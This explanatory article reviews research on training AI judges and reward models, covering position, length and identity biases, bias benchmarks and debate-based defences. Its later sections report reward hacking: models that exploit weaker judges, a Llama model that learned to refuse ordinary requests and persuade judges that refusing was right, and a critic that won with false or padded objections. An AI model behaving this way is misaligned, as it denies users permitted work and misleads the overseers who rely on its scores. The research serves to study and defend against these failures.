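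1. The developer takes a pair of answers and records which one is better. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 pairs. In 5,000 of them, both answers tackled a maths problem and the worse one reached the wrong result. The other 17,000 were everyday requests with no single right answer, so the researchers had a model write the worse answer to a slightly altered version of the request.
2. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict several times. The attempts differ because the model generates text partly at random.
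3. Each attempt earns 1 if the verdict matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm makes the attempts that beat the average for their pair more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on

(reward − average reward for the pair) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at a pair and gets six right. Each correct attempt scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Random mistakes leave some correct attempts to learn from, but a bias that makes all eight attempts wrong leaves none. Such a bias can weaken only through training on other pairs, where it decides only some of the attempts.

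Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, but the judges also learned useful ways to reason, such as listing criteria and working out their own answer for comparison. On RewardBench, the smaller judge's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 85.7% and the larger one's from 85.4% to 93.3%. Penalising wrong verdicts as well as rewarding right ones brought no overall benefit, probably because the training formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, which cancels out the larger gap between the two rewards.

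### Correct in one order or in both

Whitehouse and colleagues compared two rewards. One paid the judge for each correct verdict. The other paid only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders. They tested the smaller judge on about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions:

| Training | Average accuracy | Verdict changed when answers swapped places | Correct in both orders |
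|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Reward for each correct verdict | 58.8% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Reward only if correct in both orders | 58.3% | 28.7% | 43.9% |

The ordinary accuracy reward removed some of the judge's sensitivity to order, and the stricter reward reduced it further by about the same amount. Accuracy was almost the same under both. As in the tests of newer judges, not every changed verdict reflects position bias.

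An accuracy reward discourages position bias because the bias lowers accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when it relies on the content, but in one case in five it ignores the content and picks the first answer. If the order of the two answers is random, those picks are right half the time, and overall accuracy is 66%, four points lower than if the judge always relied on the content.

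But if the judge can't tell which answer is better, picking the first one costs nothing. The table shows the average reward per pair for three ways of handling such cases, assuming that the longer answer is better half the time:

| What the judge does | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.25 |
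| Always picks the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stricter reward discourages position bias even on these pairs, but it also gives the judge an incentive to adopt some other fixed rule. The results weakly support this. The judge got about 27% of pairs wrong in both orders with the stricter reward, compared with at most 24% with the ordinary one.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score one answer at a time, so that order couldn't matter. The 8-billion-parameter version scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of pairs and scored the two equally in 9.4%. Breaking the ties at random would make it right 58.5% of the time, about as often as the judges that compared answers side by side. Removing position bias made the verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate on average.

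### An average that hides the swings

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an AI judge of creative writing at Alibaba. They first trained it on reasoning examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. To avoid passing on this bias, they kept only the pairs of answers that Claude had judged correctly in both orders.

They then trained the judge with a reward of 1 for scoring the better answer higher and −1 for scoring it lower. Each answer came first equally often in the training data. As training went on, the judge's average preference for the first answer approached 50%, as expected from the example above, but it still varied from batch to batch. A judge that picks the first answer in 60% of cases in one batch and 40% in the next looks fair on average, even though it is biased within each batch.

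To reduce these swings, Jia and colleagues changed how much the judge learned from each correct verdict. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first answer, the adjustment shrinks by 20% for correctly choosing a first answer and grows by 20% for correctly choosing a second. The ordinary accuracy reward had corrected the average, but targeting the variation required this separate rule.

### When a misleading cue pays

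Developers can easily randomise the order of two answers, but they can't randomise length in the same way. Better answers are often longer because they contain more information, so a judge can earn reward by favouring length.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of training pairs. Before the judge considers the content, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. The content of one pair then favours the shorter answer by 1.3 to 1. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds are

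1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15 to 1 in favour of the longer answer.

When the content favors the shorter answer, the longer one is still better about 54% of the time, so the accuracy reward trains the judge to pick the longer one. If the developer later uses this judge on a model that pads good and bad answers alike, length no longer predicts quality. The shorter answer in such a pair is then better 57% of the time, but the judge still picks the longer one.

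More training on the same pairs won't fix this, because the judge is using length correctly for those pairs. The developer has to change the pairs:

| Share of training pairs in which the longer answer is better | What an accuracy reward teaches |
|---|---|
| 60% | Favour length unless the content favours the shorter answer by more than 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | Ignore length |
| 40% | Penalise length unless the content favours the longer answer by more than 1.5 to 1 |

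A developer with 1,000 pairs of the first kind could bring the share in which the longer answer is better down to 50% by adding 200 pairs in which it is worse. Adding 500 would bring the share down to 40% and create a bias towards shorter answers. Balancing the whole collection may not be enough. If longer answers are better in 70% of essay pairs and 30% of maths pairs, the overall share can be 50% while the judge learns to favour longer answers in essays and shorter ones in maths.

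An accuracy reward can still reduce the influence of style when the training pairs give the judge a better basis for its verdicts. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from small differences in content, Whitehouse and colleagues' smaller judge improved from 54.0% to 73.4%.

### Testing twelve biases

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a test that covers twelve biases. Seven concern the style of an answer, such as its length, confidence, formatting or use of citations. The others concern the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer one of them, a phrase suggesting that the second corrects the first, and statements about the author's gender or race.

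The researchers began with pairs of answers that people had compared. For the style tests, a Gemini model added the misleading feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. Another Gemini model checked that the better answer was still better. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

Accuracy is a poor guide to bias, as two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B show. Both judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly. After the pairs were changed, the model from the Skywork series lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts, while the other lost 23.3%. The real difference is probably larger, because some verdicts change by chance. The Skywork model's verdicts went from right to wrong in 288 cases and from wrong to right in 243, which nearly cancelled out. For the other model, the figures were 588 and 161.

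Zhou and colleagues then trained a judge from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One version learned from ordinary pairs. Another also saw pairs in which GPT-4o had written a worse answer with a misleading feature, or in which the prompt contained a misleading cue. Both versions earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost half a point for a badly formatted one:

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with misleading cues | Correct verdicts lost | JudgeBench score |
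|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy reward on ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Accuracy reward with added bias pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |

JudgeBench is a separate set of difficult comparisons, and its score counts only verdicts that are correct in both orders. Training on ordinary pairs greatly improved that score but removed less than a quarter of the judge's sensitivity to misleading cues. The added pairs cut the remaining sensitivity by almost half. As in the length example, the reward needed little change once the training pairs no longer favoured the cue.

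However, the last judge was more accurate with the misleading cues than without them. It may have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer. JudgeBiasBench's style tests put the cue in the worse answer, so they can't detect the kind of overcorrection that Lukassen and colleagues found by padding the better answer.

Adding more bias pairs didn't help. With as many bias pairs as ordinary pairs, instead of a quarter as many, the judge lost 11.9% of its correct verdicts, and its score on another general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

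### Biases the training didn't cover

Developers can add pairs only for biases they know about. Other researchers had trained a detector to spot four biases in a judge's verdicts and suggest corrections. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this detector with three judges on three biases it had not been trained to spot: those towards fake authority, confident wording and professional formatting.

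In five of the nine combinations, the judge did worse with the detector's advice than without it. Most of the losses were one to three percentage points. The detector helped all three judges resist fake authority, so some of its training carried over, but not reliably.

A written warning about fake authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 91%, compared with 81% for the detector. Asking Claude to check its own verdict for the bias afterwards raised accuracy only to 84%. In these checks, Claude often identified a citation as fake but still concluded that it hadn't influenced the verdict.

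Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model, could survive training for the same reason as length bias. If the judge's own model wrote most of the better answers in the training pairs, favouring that model's style would earn reward. In a related test, Yin and colleagues had Claude review an earlier verdict that the prompt attributed either to Claude or to another model. The attribution changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points for any of the seven biases they tested. This suggests that Claude doesn't defend a verdict just because the prompt attributes it to Claude. The test doesn't show whether Claude favours answers it wrote, which it might recognise without being told.

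### Labels that carry human bias

An accuracy reward encourages a judge to reproduce the reference verdicts, including any prejudice in them. Zhou and colleagues looked for such prejudice by adding a phrase like "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer. When the phrase mentioned race, seven reward models reversed 18% to 55% of their correct verdicts, compared with 13% to 30% for seven general-purpose language models.

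Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models have learned discriminatory associations. That is plausible, since developers train reward models directly on preference labels, but a judge might penalise any irrelevant opening, such as a statement about race at the start of an answer about square roots. A fairer test would compare that statement with an equally irrelevant phrase that doesn't mention identity. The experiment also didn't trace the effect to particular labels, so it can't show how much of it came from the people who wrote the labels.

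If the bias comes from the labels, a developer could collect new ones with the identity cues removed, then add the cues back at random so that they don't correlate with the labels.

### Paying a judge to look things up

People usually work harder when they are paid for accuracy, but an AI judge rewarded for accuracy may learn to do less work. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before comparing two long answers. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge stopped searching, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate.

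One likely reason is that guessing earns half the reward immediately, while searching earns more only after the judge has learned to do it well. Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding up to half a point for choosing suitable search tools, but only when the verdict was correct. When they rewarded searches regardless of the verdict, the judge searched far too much.

With the combined reward, a judge based on a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91% accuracy on three test sets. Another judge, which learned from the same pairs but couldn't search, reached 68%. The two judges started from different models, which may explain part of the gap. The test also favoured a judge that could search. To create each pair, the researchers had one model answer a question with and without a source document, then labelled the answer written with the document as better, so finding similar documents was an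 unusually direct way to reach the right verdict.

Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, the judge also couldn't earn reward by favouring a particular model.

### Models trained to please a judge

Developers often train judges so that they can use them to train other models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge is safe to use this way. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, score answers from 0 to 9. They treated these scores as the correct verdicts and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match them. They then trained other models to earn high scores from the Qwen3 judges and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

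Agreement in this table is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | What happened to gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
| The same, with scoring guides from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Fell as training continued |
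| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then rewards | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

In all four cases, the smaller judge gave nearly perfect scores by the end. In the first three, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, showing that the models were exploiting the smaller judge instead of improving, which is known as reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this but didn't prevent it.

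The researchers' reading of the answers cast doubt on the last judge's apparent success. A Llama model trained with a similar but smaller reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade the judge that refusing was right. It did this in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against the tactic didn't stop it.

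The tactic also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which ranked the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. The other trained models scored much lower on that benchmark, so the tactic doesn't emerge equally in every model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both from 2025, and newer judges might resist the tactic.

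Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have given the smaller judge the same weaknesses, so that a model that learned to fool one could also fool the other. If so, a developer who uses a stronger judge to check a weaker one should avoid training the weaker judge on the stronger judge's reasoning. People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers, since the AI judges may all be making the same mistake.

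### Adding a critic during training

Debate is another defence, because a critic can point out when an answer is exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a Gemini model learned to solve difficult maths problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model played solver and critic, and the judge didn't change during training.

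Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver increasingly wrote text designed to influence the judge, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed close to that level. Rewarding the solver directly for correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly.

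The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain because, on tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. But the debate version also trained more slowly, with smaller adjustments and only half of each batch devoted to the solver, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

Models may learn to exploit a judge more easily than they learn mathematics. With only a fifth of the training problems, a solver rewarded for pleasing the judge carried that skill over to new problems better than a solver rewarded for correct answers carried over its mathematical skill. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas each maths problem needs its own solution. A model can therefore learn to exploit a systematic bias unusually easily.

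The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote increasingly long objections and soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. The critic often admitted that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end because doing so lowered its reward.

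The researchers also rewarded the critic for accuracy, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a model can recognise a mistake and still struggle to convince a weaker judge. A developer who has reference answers may do better to train the judge on them than to train a critic to persuade a fixed judge.

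Debate training worked less well in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues. According to the DeepMind paper, it made the solver in that experiment more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections and reward hacking got worse. The solver could already do most of the problems before training, and Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning, which the DeepMind team thinks they did to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models. It isn't clear which of these differences explain why debate protected the judge only in the DeepMind experiment.
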